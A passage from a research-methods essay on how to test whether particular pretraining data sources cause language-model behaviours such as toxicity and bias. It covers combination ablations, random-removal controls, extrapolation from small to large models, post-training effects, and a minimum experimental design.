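In the second case, adding A first changes nothing and adding it second raises toxicity by 22 points, so its value is again 11. Shapley values divide the total fairly but don't show that deleting only forum A reduces toxicity by 2 points in the first case and 22 in the second. Researchers should therefore publish the result for each combination as well as the averages.

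Overlap is plausible in the Pile, where Common Crawl and OpenWeb both consist of web pages. Longpre and colleagues removed near-duplicate documents before training, but the same slur or stereotype can still occur on thousands of pages. Removing either web domain alone made models worse at identifying toxic text. Removing both could reduce this ability much more than either result suggests, and training a model without both would be the most direct test.

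Testing every combination of nine domains would require 2⁹ = 512 corpora, not counting repeated runs. Testing only the full corpus, each single removal and each pair of removals would require 46 corpora.

Merging models by averaging their weights, as in *Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging*, could reduce the computation needed for this. For all 231 pairs of 22 research fields, this method would take 640 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), compared with 2,688 for training a model on every pair. When the parts were of equal size, the perplexity of merged models on text from outside the training corpora correlated at 0.95 to 0.99 with that of models trained on the combined text. In a test with larger, uneven parts, the correlation was 0.91 for text from 4chan.

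But merging hasn't been tested on the comparison that source removal requires, which is between all the parts and all but one. Its developers compared only combinations with the same number of parts. They also say that merging may be less reliable when the parts overlap heavily, and overlap is the reason to test combinations. For now, merging is most useful for choosing which few combinations to train in full.

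### Choosing what to compare

Every removal also takes away some amount of text, whatever that text contains. A control that removes the same amount at random splits the measured change into two parts:

B(full) − B(without *j*) = [B(full) − B(random removal)] + [B(random removal) − B(without *j*)].

The first part is the effect of having less text, and the second is the effect of losing source *j* in particular.

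In Rosser and Lee's test with financial advice, removing the half of the examples that influence functions ranked highest lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 18.72% to 12.15%, a drop of 6.57 points. Removing a random half lowered it by 4.78 points, so choosing examples by influence accounted for only 1.79 points of the drop.

For a pretraining source, the random control should match the source's number of tokens. If it matched the number of documents, the control for books would remove far too little text, because books are much longer than the average document. Each run should also use a new random selection, since one selection could be unusual by chance.

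Removing a source raises the share of every other source, and a control with text removed at random doesn't reproduce this change. Random removal would leave books at 6.9% of the deduplicated Pile, whereas removing Common Crawl raises their share to about 9.4%. If the model without Common Crawl is more toxic than the control, the cause could be the missing web pages or the larger share of books. No single experiment can separate these, because the shares must add up to 100%. Researchers can instead replace Common Crawl with, for example, fresh encyclopedia articles in one set of runs and fresh news in another. If toxicity changes in the same direction both times, the substitute is less likely to be the cause.

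Attributing an effect to *toxic* text requires a more closely matched control than attributing it to a source. Highly toxic documents in C4 also tend to be longer and score higher for quality, so a good control for a toxicity filter would remove non-toxic documents of similar length, quality and subject. If both removals reduced the model's ability to identify toxicity by the same amount, the toxic content itself would not be the cause.

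### From small models to large ones

Most removal experiments use models with at most a few billion parameters, because larger ones cost too much to train repeatedly. Magnusson and colleagues tested how well small models predict which data is better for larger ones. They trained 1,050 models on their 25 data recipes, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. The ranking of recipes at 150 million parameters correctly predicted about 80% of pairwise comparisons at 1 billion. Eight methods that extrapolated from several sizes did no better for the same amount of computation.

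With 25 recipes there are 300 pairs, so 80% accuracy still means about 60 wrong predictions. Mistakes are likely to be more common when two recipes perform similarly, as often happens when they differ by only one source. The tests also covered only general question answering, and even there predictability varied a lot. Results on BoolQ were almost impossible to predict from smaller models.

The choice of measure made a large difference. When Magnusson and colleagues used the probability a small model assigned to the right answer, instead of whether it chose that answer, they could predict more than 80% of comparisons on five benchmarks with 0.01% of the computing power. On two coding tests, the same change raised the accuracy of their predictions from about chance to 80%.

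A similar measure for toxicity could compare the probabilities a model assigns to continuations that people have already labelled toxic or harmless. It would vary more smoothly than the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25, and it would need no automatic scorer. But it would measure the model's response to fixed examples rather than the toxicity of the text it writes, so researchers would first have to check that the two change together.

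Effects can grow or shrink with model size. Rathi and Radford's filtered models were worse at recognising medical text than a model trained on everything, but the gap narrowed as the models grew, so a small model would have exaggerated the loss. When Biderman and colleagues changed pronouns in the training data, bias on CrowS-Pairs fell most clearly in larger models. A result at one size therefore needs to be repeated at least once at a clearly different size before anyone applies it to much larger models.

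### From base models to assistants

Post-training can preserve the effect of a source, hide it or reverse it. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this for cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three random seeds for every combination. They measured 32 biases in each of the 12 resulting models.

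Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. Grouping the models by pretraining gave a silhouette score of 0.10, while grouping them by instruction data gave 0.03. The score is 1 when groups are perfectly separate and about 0 when they overlap, so even 0.10 means that the groups overlap heavily. Fully fine-tuned versions of two other models, Llama 2 and Mistral, showed the same pattern.

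These results don't show that pretraining *data* causes the biases, because OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design. Itzhak and colleagues say one way to test this would be to train the same model on different corpora and then give every copy the same instruction data, but they consider it too expensive. Chang and colleagues used that design to study refusal and found that the safety examples in post-training mattered more than the pretraining recipe. The effect of training data on toxicity can even reverse. Li and colleagues' 4chan models were more toxic than clean ones before detoxification and less toxic afterwards. An attribution made with base models therefore applies only to base models until someone repeats the test after post-training.

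### The minimum design for a credible claim

Anyone who wants to show that a source causes a behaviour needs at least the following:

1. **A plan before training.** Choose one main measure and the smallest difference that would matter, estimate the variation between runs from a pilot, and calculate how many models are necessary.
2. **Three corpora.** Train that number of models on the full corpus, on the corpus without the source, and on the corpus without an equal number of randomly chosen tokens. Keep the length of training the same. If another source probably contains the same material, add one corpus without that source and one without both.
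3. **Independent grading.** Score all the output together, using a fixed version of a scorer that played no part in choosing the data. Have people label a sample from each group without knowing its source, and publish the output.
4. **Complete results.** Report every run, give a margin of error that covers both models and test items, and correct for the number of sources tested.
5. **A test of the intended use.** For a claim about larger models, repeat the comparison at a second size. For a claim about assistants, repeat it after identical post-training with several seeds.

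If runs vary as much as they did in the refusal experiment, detecting a 5-point difference takes eight models per corpus, or 24 for the three basic corpora. Li and colleagues' models took at most 192 GPU-hours each, so 24 would take up to about 4,600. By comparison, Magnusson and colleagues used roughly 820,000 GPU-hours for their pretraining experiments.
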